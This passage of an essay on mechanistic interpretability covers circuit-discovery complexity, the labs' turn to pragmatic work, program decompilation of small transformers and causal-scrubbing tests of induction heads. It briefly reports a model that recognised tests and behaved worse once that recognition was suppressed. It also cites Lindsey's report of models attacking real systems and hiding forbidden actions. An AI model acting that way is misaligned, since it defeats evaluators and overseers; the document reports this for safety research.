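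However, that figure is an average, which would barely change if the removal ruined the model's answers in one case out of 10,000, so the result does not resolve Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about unusual cases. Outsiders also can't tell whether these methods would work on the laboratories' own models, whose architectures are not public, as testingthewaters notes.

### The cost of searching

Even if a short description exists, finding it might take too long. For example, a researcher might want the smallest set of attention heads in GPT-2 small that can produce some behaviour on its own. The model has 144 heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. That is too many to test one by one, though a clever algorithm might not have to try them all.

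Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether such algorithms can exist. They formalized many versions of the problem for networks made only of MLP layers, and proved that many of them are intractable. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm that solves every case of an intractable problem has a running time that grows explosively with network size. Many versions remain intractable even if some feature of the network or circuit stays small, or if an approximate answer is enough. They also identified more modest questions that algorithms can answer efficiently.

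These results concern the worst case. A common way to prove that a problem is hard is to encode a difficult puzzle in it, so that solving the problem also solves the puzzle. There is no obvious reason for training to produce weights that encode such a puzzle. Some kinds of scheduling problem are intractable in the worst case, yet engineers routinely solve large ones because those that arise in practice have structure that an algorithm can use. Trained networks may have such structure too, but the theorems do not settle whether they do.

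The theorems also concern the difficulty of searching for a circuit, so they don't imply that the smallest circuit is large. A researcher who already has a hypothesis can skip the search and test the hypothesis with interventions on a sample of inputs. Proving that the hypothesis holds for every input can still take a great deal of computation, as the work on compact proofs showed.

In practice, researchers use methods that aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces one called CircuitLasso. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model the researcher chooses to examine, so doubling the places roughly quadruples the computation. That is manageable, but a fast method can still return the wrong circuit.

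The hardness results rule out a tool that quickly finds the smallest circuit in any network, including one designed to be confusing. A claim that a circuit is the smallest, or that nothing else in the model contributes, needs its own evidence. Finding the shortest program is harder still, since mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do it for every possible output, even with unlimited time. A researcher can show that a model has a short description by writing one, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that none exists.

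### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

Failed attempts are stronger evidence when strong teams have made many of them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks.

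Some of their reasons concern the difficulty of the original goal. They mention superposition, especially when a feature is spread over several layers. They also mention self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that a researcher has removed, so the removed component looks less important than it was. Models also increasingly work through long exchanges and use outside tools, and an explanation of a single pass through the network covers only a small part of that process.

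Another reason comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. These networks rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The rewritten activations always differed somewhat from the originals, and this error was not just noise, because larger autoencoders found new concepts in it. One would expect this if the full list of features is extremely long, but it could also mean that sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool.

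Nanda and colleagues suggest that networks have some legible structure, which drives the most important aspects of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability research has made progress on the legible structure but little on the heuristics. Even for addition, which a short program can perform, language models seem to use many heuristics. If this picture is right, short programs should explain much of what a model does but keep failing in unusual cases. Nanda and colleagues add that their change of strategy does not depend on this picture.

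They also argue that partial understanding is often enough. Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but turned out to be good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted the difference to make it less aware that it was in a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 percent. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda said that the field's efforts towards near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem.

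Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were making progress.

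Most of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Researchers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing it down. Lindsey gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

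The two announcements are good evidence that complete explanations of large models are not close, but weaker evidence that they are impossible. A team with urgent problems would have reason to change course even if it could achieve full understanding in 20 years, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment. Neither team spent most of its effort looking for short symbolic programs, so their disappointment is only indirect evidence about program-level hypotheses.

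### The case for aiming at full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the original goal. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and it is easy to build up the wrong picture. A proper debugger shows a programmer at once which assumptions were mistaken. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ a lot from current ones. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

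As evidence of progress, Gao compares explanations of two behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The 2022 circuit for the John and Mary sentence had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it left the MLPs unexplained. A newer method that Gao worked on needs about half a dozen channels and neurons for the other behaviour. However, that method trains new models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison shows that a network can carry out such a behaviour simply, but not that GPT-2 does. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models, but admits that full understanding "might not even be possible".

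Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation quality he and his colleagues can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. He treats this as a normal stage in a young field and suggests a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, as a possible next target.

A commenter on Gao's post replied that if the goal is for one person to understand everything about a model, it is unattainable, because the world is very detailed and AI systems take in much of that detail. Gao could instead ask only that a person be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, the person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. Gao could weaken the goal further and accept good but inconclusive arguments. The commenter thinks self-repair makes even these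 hard to produce, and doubts that this version differs much from the pragmatic approach.

The second step is the strongest part of this reply, and it also applies to programs. A five-line program for a behaviour may be easy to understand, but the claim that nothing else in the model affects the behaviour covers billions of weights. A researcher can support that claim by testing many varied inputs, but the tests will miss inputs no one thought of.

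### Making the description shorter on purpose

Gao mentions parameter decomposition as another promising approach. Unlike most methods, which split up a model's activations, it splits up the weights. It addresses the objection by minimising description length. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a version of it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*.

The method splits the weights into components and trains the components to meet three conditions. They should add up to the original weights, only a few should be necessary on any given input, and each should be simple, meaning that it reads from and writes to few directions.

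Suppose a network has 1,000 components and uses 10 of them on some input. It takes about 10 bits to name one component out of 1,000, so 100 bits are enough to record which ones the network used. To follow the calculation on that input, a person would have to understand only those 10 simple components. The description of the whole network is still long, because it has to include all 1,000.

In principle, this could help show whether a model's algorithm is separate from its table of facts. A component the model uses on almost every input would be part of a general procedure, while one it uses only for questions about Canberra would be more like a table entry. If most components fell between these extremes, the distinction would not be very useful.

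Braun and colleagues tested their method on small models whose mechanisms they already knew, and found that it took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made it more robust and reduced the compute it needs. They use simpler components and train a predictor of which ones matter on each input. They then randomly weaken the components that the predictor rates as unimportant and check that the output stays the same. Both methods can sometimes recover a short description of each calculation from a network's weights, but the test networks were small and already known to have such descriptions.

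### Which claims the objection threatens

It seems infeasible to describe a whole language model with a short program. The model's stored knowledge alone makes the program too long, unless it can refer to a large external table. Even with such a table, the program would have to cover how words are used and the many heuristics that each apply only rarely, and neither seems likely to fit in a program that a person could read. A long program made of readable parts remains possible, though no one has written one. It would resemble a large software project more than a RASP program.

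The objection is weaker against programs for single behaviours, though how much weaker depends on the behaviour. Induction copies tokens from the text and needs no stored facts, so the argument about knowledge hardly applies to it. A program that answers geography questions would need a table of facts. Unusual cases are the main difficulty for both. The researcher has to state which inputs the program covers and how often it fails on them, and can't assume that a search has found every part of the model that contributes to the behaviour.

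Narrowing a claim from a behaviour to one component doesn't always make it safer, because a program may describe the component correctly and still explain little of what the model does. This can happen if the model spreads a fact over many neurons, or if other attention heads take over when a researcher removes one. The recent results on neurons make it more likely that researchers can describe individual components in a few words.

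The objection is weakest against claims about a single intermediate variable. A researcher can test whether a model represents "the capital of the country in the question" without listing every capital. Hendrycks and Hiscott's own alternative also relies on finding meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons. Finding where a model stores a variable may take a long search, but checking a proposed location takes only a set of interchange interventions.

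## Programs extracted from small transformers trained on one task

Program-level hypotheses should be most likely to work on models trained on a single task such as sorting, because these models have no facts to store and a short program for the task exists. Earlier attempts to extract programs automatically mostly used networks compiled from a known program or built with a special architecture. Huang and colleagues start from transformers trained in the ordinary way and don't guess the algorithm in advance. Their method rewrites the transformer as a very long program, deletes the lines that make little difference, and replaces learned matrices with named operations where it can.

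### Rewriting the weights as a program

The method produces programs in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), which resembles a real transformer more closely than RASP does. In D-RASP, `select` gives every pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Each `select` contains a matrix of scores, which might specify how strongly a position holding "b" attends to one holding "a". `element_wise_op` acts as an MLP, and `project` converts a variable into scores for the next token.

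Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token and position at each place in the input. The program builds later variables from these, so most have one entry per token or per position. A person can read such a variable, whereas a single dimension of the residual stream usually has no clear meaning.

A transformer with one layer and one attention head becomes a program of 13 lines. The residual stream starts as the sum of a token encoding and a position encoding. The head computes both its query and its key from this sum, so multiplying them gives four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each product becomes a `select` line. The head then copies information about tokens and positions, which takes two `aggregate` lines, and the MLP takes one line. There are now five variables, and each can affect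 the output through its own `project` line. A final line adds up the scores and turns them into probabilities.

This step does not simplify anything. The long program is exact, and Huang and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum of its variables recovers the residual stream at every layer. The variables therefore correspond to something inside the network, whereas those of a program fitted to the network's outputs might not.

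### Making layer normalization linear

The proof assumes that layer normalization can be made linear. Before a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, layer normalization subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned constants. The division makes each component's effect depend on all the others, so no one can write the components as separate lines of code. For example, if a head writes the value 2 into the stream and the standard deviation is 4, the next layer reads 0.5. If other components raise the standard deviation to 8, the next layer reads 0.25.

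Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a fixed number, so that a 2 always has the same effect. They search for the best number at each place where the model normalizes, without retraining its weights, and check whether the outputs still match. If no choice of numbers makes them match, the method fails. This check determined nearly all of the results below.

### Deleting lines and naming the rest

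To shorten the program, the method puts a gate on each connection between parts of the model. It then trains the gates to keep the outputs close to the original model's with as few gates open as possible. A closed gate replaces the information on that connection with a constant, and the method learns the constant that does the least damage. This is more lenient than ablation with a badly chosen constant, which could make a component look more important than it is.

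Decompilation counts as successful if some shortened program agrees with the model on at least 90 percent of inputs. On tasks with long answers, the program must match the model's answer at every position. If several programs pass, Huang and colleagues select the shortest.

The method then tries to replace the learned matrices and MLPs with operations from a small library. For example, `k==q` selects positions where the key equals the query, and "harden" keeps only the largest entry of a variable. A replacement stays if the program still matches the model. Otherwise, a person has to read the matrix as a chart or study which inputs to the MLP lead to which outputs. In the published programs, the library covers 34 percent of `select` operations, 30 percent of `project` operations and 19 percent of MLP operations, so people still have to interpret most operations of each type.

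One of the shortest programs finds the most frequent character in a string.

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out),
                     special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is a start marker, the letters "o b r o" and a separator. The empty brackets in the first line mean that every position gets equal attention, so at the separator `a1` holds each token's share of the input: one third for "o" and one sixth for each other token. The second line uses these shares as scores for the next token and ignores the two markers. "o" has the highest score, so the program outputs "o". The original model had four attention heads, an MLP and a residual stream with 256 dimensions.

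The program for sorting is less tidy because no operation in the library matches its `select` matrix, which gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one. The pattern is still easy to see on a chart. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, the program picks the smallest number, 4, then 9, the next one up, then 10 and 15. This program also differs from the usual RASP program for sorting, which counts how many numbers are smaller than each one. So the method can find an algorithm that the researcher would not have written down first.

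In some programs, most of the computation happens in an operation that no one has named. One model had to recognise strings made of an even number of a's. Its program finds the start of the string and passes that position and the current position to an MLP, which determines whether the distance between them is even. A chart of the MLP's outputs shows them alternating correctly, but the program doesn't specify how the MLP computes them.

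### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks covered 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule such as "every bracket is closed". For the formal languages, the model had to list which symbols could come next. For each task, they chose the model that did best on long inputs. The table counts a model as generalizing if it got at least 90 percent of the longest inputs right.

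| | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks that failed were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated characters. We would expect this pattern if, as Zhou and colleagues conjecture, transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. It is stronger evidence for the conjecture than their behavioural tests, because the programs here were extracted from the weights.

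The evidence of a link between failed decompilation and failure to generalize is stronger for the algorithmic tasks than for the languages. Decompilation failed on eight of the 17 languages, including all three on which the models did not generalize. If the two were unrelated, all three would be among the eight about 8 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for the algorithmic tasks is under 1 percent.

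Models for five languages generalized perfectly but could not be decompiled. One of these models had to recognize strings of brackets nested at most three deep. The method worked for maximum depths of two, four and twelve. The program for depth four allows another opening bracket only while opening brackets outnumber closing ones by fewer than four. Replacing "four" with "three" would give an equally short program for depth three. That task is no harder to program, so the failure must come from the particular network or from the method.

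Training the same architecture from different random starting points also shows that whether a model generalizes is only loosely linked to whether it can be decompiled. Huang and colleagues trained ten models on each of the eight algorithmic tasks where models had generalized. On copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten models generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, which interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten generalized but two could be decompiled.

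The link may have a less interesting explanation. The program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a model that breaks down beyond 50 may make erratic mistakes that no short program would reproduce. To check, Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect on the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and required the program to match them only on the training lengths. The method could then decompile three of the models but not the other three, so erratic mistakes on long inputs explain some of the failures but not all.

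The three successes are relevant to language models because a researcher might reasonably want a program that holds for ordinary text but not for extreme inputs. But such a program could not explain why the model fails outside its usual range. In the small models, the extracted programs stopped matching on longer inputs, where layer normalization started to matter.

### How much the extracted programs explain

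The programs are fairly stable across models. Ten models trained to find the most frequent character had seven different sets of remaining connections but all produced the same program. A four-layer model trained on the same task produced essentially the same three lines. A program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each step, so it can show similarities between models that are hard to see in their circuits.

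The program that describes a model can change with further training even if the model's behaviour stays the same. For the task of copying strings without repeated pairs, a program extracted partway through training looked for a matching current token and a matching previous token separately, then added the two scores. By the end of training, the model was instead using an MLP to combine three neighbouring tokens into a single variable, though it was no more accurate than before. A developer who extracts a program from one version of a model would have to check it again after further training.

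The 90 percent threshold is also weaker than it looks, because a program can pass it after pruning and then fall below it when named operations replace the learned ones. This happened to two of the published programs, whose agreement with their models dropped from 92 to 80 percent and from 94 to 86 percent. Huang and colleagues report that final agreement averages 95 percent across all the programs.

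Agreement between outputs tests only what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. The programs have more than matching outputs to support them, because their variables started out as exact parts of the model's computation. But the pruning shows only that the remaining lines are sufficient when well-chosen constants replace everything else. The deleted parts may still be active in the real model, perhaps duplicating what the remaining lines do. Interchange interventions on individual variables would test the programs more directly.

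### The length of the full program

The exact translation grows so quickly because every head makes a new version of every existing variable. The growth is easy to calculate from the line-counting code that Huang and colleagues provide. If each layer has H heads and V variables exist before a layer, that layer's heads create H × V new variables.

- Each head needs V² `select` lines, one for each pairing of a query variable with a key variable, and V `aggregate` lines.
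- After the heads, there are (1 + H)V variables. If the program gives each of them its own MLP operation, this takes another (1 + H)V lines and doubles the number of variables.

A layer therefore adds HV² + (2H + 1)V lines and leaves 2(1 + H)V variables. After the last layer, the program has one `project` line per variable, then two final lines.

Every model starts with two variables. In a model with one layer of four heads, the layer adds 16 + 18 = 34 lines and leaves 20 variables, so the program has 34 + 20 + 2 = 56 lines. A model with four layers of four heads has 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 variables before its successive layers. Its program has 16,201,616 lines, almost all of them in the last layer. Both totals match the published ones, and pruning reduced both programs to three lines.

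Huang and colleagues do not give a figure for any language model, but the same formula can be applied to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The number of variables would grow 26-fold with each layer, and the program would have about 6.5 × 10³² lines. If each layer used a single MLP operation for all its variables, the program would have about 1.7 × 10²⁶ lines.

These numbers don't necessarily rule out scaling the method, because it never writes out the full program. It starts with connections between whole heads and MLPs, and deleting one of these removes every line that depends on it. GPT-2 small has only about 33,000 such connections, and researchers already prune graphs of this kind when they look for circuits. The method splits the remaining connections into separate paths only after this pruning.

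So the length of the full program matters less than how many connections survive this first round. Even a few can make a program unreadable if they form long chains. Suppose pruning left one head in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and no MLPs, and each head read everything before it. The number of variables would double at every layer and reach 8,192. A readable program needs few components and short paths between them. Pruning could leave such a program for a single behaviour of a language model, but the results on small models don't show whether it would.

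### What would have to hold for a language model

GPT-2, as OpenAI released it, does not satisfy the layer normalization assumption. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing all the normalizations at once broke the model beyond repair. Replacing them one at a time, and training the model a little after each replacement so that its other weights could adapt, worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity was about 7 percent higher for the smallest model and 1 to 3 percent higher for the others than in models that had the same amount of extra training but kept their normalization.

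A program extracted from such a model would describe the altered model, which predicts text almost as well as the original but works somewhat differently. Baroni and colleagues found that the altered models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, some neurons that normally help regulate confidence no longer had any effect. The largest model also failed badly on a tiny number of texts from The Pile, a varied text collection. These failures raised its average loss (prediction error) there from 2.4 to 130, though its median loss barely changed. An extracted program could therefore describe the original model accurately on nearly all text and still be badly wrong about it in rare cases.

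Newer methods suggest that failures this extreme are avoidable. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the normalizations together while training continues. Their largest GPT-2 had an average loss of 2.65 on The Pile with no normalization left. They also trained small models of up to 30 million parameters from scratch this way, and loss rose by less than 2 percent, but they caution that this may not carry over to models with billions of parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an even smaller increase in loss, 0.0087, after replacing all 25 normalizations in a GPT-2-sized model that uses a modified form of attention. Linear normalization thus seems achievable at GPT-2's scale if researchers are willing to study a slightly different model.

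Position encoding is a smaller obstacle. GPT-2 adds an encoding of each position to the residual stream, which becomes the variable `pos` in the program. Most newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the stream contains no such variable at the start. Huang and colleagues chose GPT-2's design because the theory of length generalization is best developed for it. Switching to rotation would not affect programs that ignore positions, such as the one for the most frequent character. But the induction program has to find the previous token, so it would need a new kind of `select` whose scores depend on distance.

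Vocabulary size is a harder problem. The small models used at most about 150 different tokens, so a person can look at a chart of how strongly each token attends to every other. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the same chart would have about 2.5 billion entries, some 20 times the number of parameters in GPT-2 small, and each head could need several charts. A variable that records three neighbouring tokens has about 4,000 possible values with an alphabet of 16 symbols, but more than 10¹⁴ with GPT-2's vocabulary.

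Where a named operation fits, the description doesn't grow with the vocabulary, because "the key equals the query" is equally short for any vocabulary. But the library of named operations covered only about a third of the `select` operations even on toy tasks. To describe a head that matches words of similar meaning, a program would need a definition of similarity. Researchers could group tokens into categories, but listing the categories would add to the program's description length.

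Finally, the method needs a defined task. For sorting, a researcher can generate any number of inputs and knows which part of the output to score. For a language model, someone has to decide which texts count as examples of a behaviour and which aspects of the prediction the program should reproduce. The choice of texts also affects pruning, because the method would learn constants that work well on those texts. A component could look irrelevant there and still matter for the same behaviour in other texts. Requiring agreement at every position would also be too strict for long passages. A program that agreed with the model on 99 percent of tokens, with independent errors, would match it throughout a 100-token passage only about 37 percent of the time.

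Huang and colleagues do not claim to have met these conditions. They expect a language model to contain short sub-programs at most, and they leave the search for them to future work.

### When failure counts as a finding

Huang and colleagues say that when a model does not generalize, a failure to decompile it is "an interesting scientific insight" about transformers and does not count against the method. This is reasonable, since a model that relies on a collection of unreliable shortcuts may have no short program to find. But it could make the view that transformers learn short programs very hard to refute, because any failure would show only that the particular model had not learned one.

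For the small models, the claim that generalizing models contain short programs can be tested, because anyone can measure whether a model generalizes before trying to decompile it. The prediction appeared to fail for five of the 14 languages. Huang and colleagues could partly explain one of these failures, because earlier theory implied that a related dialect of RASP could not express that language. They also acknowledge that the method can miss a short program if layer normalization is hard to make linear. This may have happened with brackets nested three deep, but blaming every such failure on the method would make the prediction hard to test.

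This problem is worse for language models because many of their behaviours have no equivalent of length generalization. If the method found no short program for how GPT-2 chooses between "strong" and "powerful", the reason could be that none exists, that the vocabulary was too large, or that the researcher chose the wrong texts. Researchers could narrow this down by running the method on networks of similar size that are known to contain a short program, since any failure there would have to come from the method. They could also start with behaviours such as copying and addition, where they can say in advance what a correct program would do and test the model on inputs much longer than usual.

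## Testing a simple program for induction on a small language model

Huang and colleagues extracted the induction program from a transformer they had trained only to copy strings. Language models have induction heads too, so induction is a good test of whether a program that works on a toy task also describes a model trained on ordinary text. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran this test on a two-layer language model.

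### How causal scrubbing works

A hypothesis about a network implies that many of the network's internal values could be swapped without hurting its performance. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis by making all of these swaps at once and measuring how much of that performance remains.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to output whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C does nothing useful. If the hypothesis is right, then when the network runs on 5, 6, 7, A's output can be replaced with its output on any input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as 8, 0, 4. Because C does nothing useful, its output can be replaced with its output on any input.

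The swaps also apply further back in the network. If A uses only the first number, whatever the other two contribute to A can come from yet another input. To allow this, the researchers give each path through the network its own copy of the input. The network then runs on a mix of inputs that match only in the ways that matter under the hypothesis. If it still performs well, the hypothesis probably omits little that matters for those inputs.

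This differs from an interchange intervention, which usually swaps in a value that should change the output in a predicted way. It also differs from setting a component to zero, a value the network may never produce there in normal use. Performance could then drop because the value is unusual rather than because information is missing. A value taken from another input is in the normal range but carries no information about the current input.

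### The textbook account of induction

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each, and no MLPs. The researchers identified one first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token, and two induction heads in the second layer. They tested the model on web text, but only on predictions after tokens where induction tends to predict better than knowing what usually follows them.

For example, the model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears for the second time, an induction head should find the earlier "ley" and copy it. The textbook account makes a claim about each of the head's three inputs:

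- The query at the second "urs" depends only on the token there.
- The key at "ley" depends only on the previous-token head, which has stored "urs" at that position.
- The value, meaning the information that the head copies, depends only on the token "ley".

The model's average loss on these predictions was 0.160. It rose by 0.053, to 0.213, when the induction heads received their information from an unrelated text. The researchers scored each hypothesis by the percentage of this gap it recovered. A score of 100 percent means the loss is as low as in the original model, and 0 percent means it is as high as with the unrelated text.

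The textbook account recovered 35 percent. When the researchers tested its claims one at a time, the claim about queries recovered 51 percent, the one about keys 79 percent and the one about values 90 percent. The combined score is close to the product of the three (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36), as it is for all the later versions. If this pattern held for longer programs, ten steps that each recovered 95 percent would together recover about 60 percent.

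Some of the researchers who wrote the original paper on induction heads guessed in advance roughly how low the score would be.

### Refining the hypothesis

The researchers then added to the hypothesis step by step.

| Version of the hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Same tokens, but through any first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
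| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Several first-layer heads run without restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Repeated-token heads count as reading the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Exceptions for punctuation and some short words | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first change accounted for many first-layer heads attending partly to their own position. These heads add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream, which the induction heads can use. The next change let the induction heads match longer patterns. In the example, "D" and "urs" have occurred before in the same order, which is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone.

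The researchers also noticed that some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Letting these heads and the previous-token head run normally raised the score to 91 percent, but the hypothesis no longer specified what those heads do. To make it more specific, the researchers treated the repeated-token heads as if they attended only to the current position, since an earlier copy of a token gives a first-layer head the same information as the token itself. They also put the restrictions on the previous-token head back. The main study ends with this version, which scored 86 percent.

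The 89 percent figure in the study's summary comes from an extra test in an appendix. That test allowed for cases in which the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a", "an" or a curly apostrophe, which the model splits into two tokens. The researchers acknowledged that their rule for these cases was partly wrong because it treated them all alike.

The first change doesn't affect the three-line program. The query still depends on the current token, the key on the previous one, and the value on the token to copy. The change only lets the network store these variables in more places, and a program doesn't specify where they are stored. So 62 percent is a fairer score for the program than 35 percent. It may still be too high, because this version lets the heads compare tokens in any way, whereas the program requires them to be equal.

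Matching three tokens does change the program. That hypothesis and the later ones are also not full programs, because they specify which tokens the information comes from and which paths it takes, but not what the heads compute from it. Turning the 86 percent version into a program would require specifying how much each matching token counts. The simple program therefore describes only part of the mechanism, even in a model this small.

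*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents the previous-token head and the induction head as sufficient for induction in a two-layer model. Two such heads can carry out induction, but the heads Redwood's model learned also rely on other information.

### A stricter test on more of the text

Four Redwood researchers followed this up on a model of the same design in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023). They tested every token in a sample of web text and used a stricter score that compared the loss on each token. The earlier study had compared average losses, so a hypothesis that made some predictions better and others worse could look right overall because the errors cancelled out.

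The textbook account scored 28 percent. Letting the same tokens act through other first-layer heads raised this to 49 percent, and matching up to three tokens raised it to 55 percent. After examining where the hypothesis still failed, the researchers proposed that one of the two induction heads was also "parroting", meaning that it made a token more likely because the token had already appeared, regardless of what came before it. For example, a text that has mentioned Newport once is likely to mention it again. Adding parroting to the hypothesis raised the score to 74 percent.

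These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but both studies improved on the textbook account in similar ways. The wider sample also revealed a second behaviour.

### The same test on a toy task

Redwood Research also applied causal scrubbing to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A short program for this task checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that no bracket closes before it opens. The researchers' broad hypothesis was that two heads carry out the first check and a third head carries out the second. This hypothesis recovered 88 percent of the model's performance. The score rose to 93 percent when they added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket.

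When the researchers then specified in full detail how these heads get their information, the score fell to 72 percent. In this test, the network classified 82 percent of strings correctly, compared with 99.99 percent normally and 61 percent when the researchers shuffled its answers. Even on a toy task with a known algorithm, it was much easier to describe what the main components compute than how they do it. The bracket percentages use a different baseline from the induction percentages, so they don't show that the bracket model is easier to explain.

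The 88 percent score also shows that a hypothesis can do well with part of the algorithm missing. The researchers had overlooked the check on the first bracket, and the score didn't reveal the omission. Redwood Research lists this as a general limitation, because causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two variables that nearly always go together in the data. It can also overrate a hypothesis that ignores components that suppress a rule when it doesn't apply.

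Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later said the project's main contribution was negative results about interpretability. Redwood Research gave up interpretability work a few months after the study, partly because of these results. Shlegeris thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy tasks. A commenter replied that existing hypotheses about models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing, so good explanations can pass the test, at least on toy tasks.

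### Explanations that break on wider inputs

Christopher Olah of Anthropic, who helped write the original descriptions of induction heads, raised a different objection on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He worried that much of the work building on causal scrubbing studied models on narrow sets of inputs. An explanation that holds on a narrow set may fail on a wider one, because components that looked simple can have other functions.

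This had happened in Olah's own work. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and soon found interesting patterns. But the explanation failed on the full range of training text, where the components also did other things and arithmetic was often not their main function. The investigation was casual, and Olah still suspected that a good explanation existed but that researchers would have to deal with superposition to find it.

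Olah worried much more about explanations that mislead in this way than about incomplete ones. A main purpose of interpretability is to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, and an incomplete explanation at least doesn't give false confidence about those inputs. Olah might even prefer to train a toy model on the narrow task, since researchers could then study it on everything it was trained to do. A Redwood researcher mostly agreed and added that sentences like the John and Mary example seem unusual for web text.

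The objection applies only partly to the induction study. The researchers used ordinary web text but selected predictions where induction was likely to help, so we can't infer from their scores what the same heads do elsewhere. A narrow test can miss behavior such as parroting.

Olah thought Redwood's refinements left the concept of induction heads intact. He saw most of them as corrections to the description, like finding that a neuron thought to detect golden retrievers really detects floppy ears. The neuron still has one job, even though the first description was wrong. The original researchers had expected some induction heads to match longer patterns, and had classed induction heads as a type of copying head, so some general copying was not surprising either. Olah's view that most induction heads mainly do induction rests on an informal look at many examples. This evidence supports a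 claim about what the heads mainly do, but not the claim that the three-line program describes them fully.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives evidence that these heads also matter in larger models. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. However, synthetic sequences are a narrow set of inputs, and ablation shows only that the heads are necessary there. The study also found that the heads adapt their attention, which helps when a token such as "New" has several continuations in one text. The three-line program would average those continuations.

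### Approximating a whole model with n-gram rules

Another approach is to approximate all of a language model's predictions without looking inside it. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) does this with rules based on n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens and counts what followed them in the training data. For each of these tokens, a rule can require an exact match, ignore the token, or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third allows any word between "the" and "dog".

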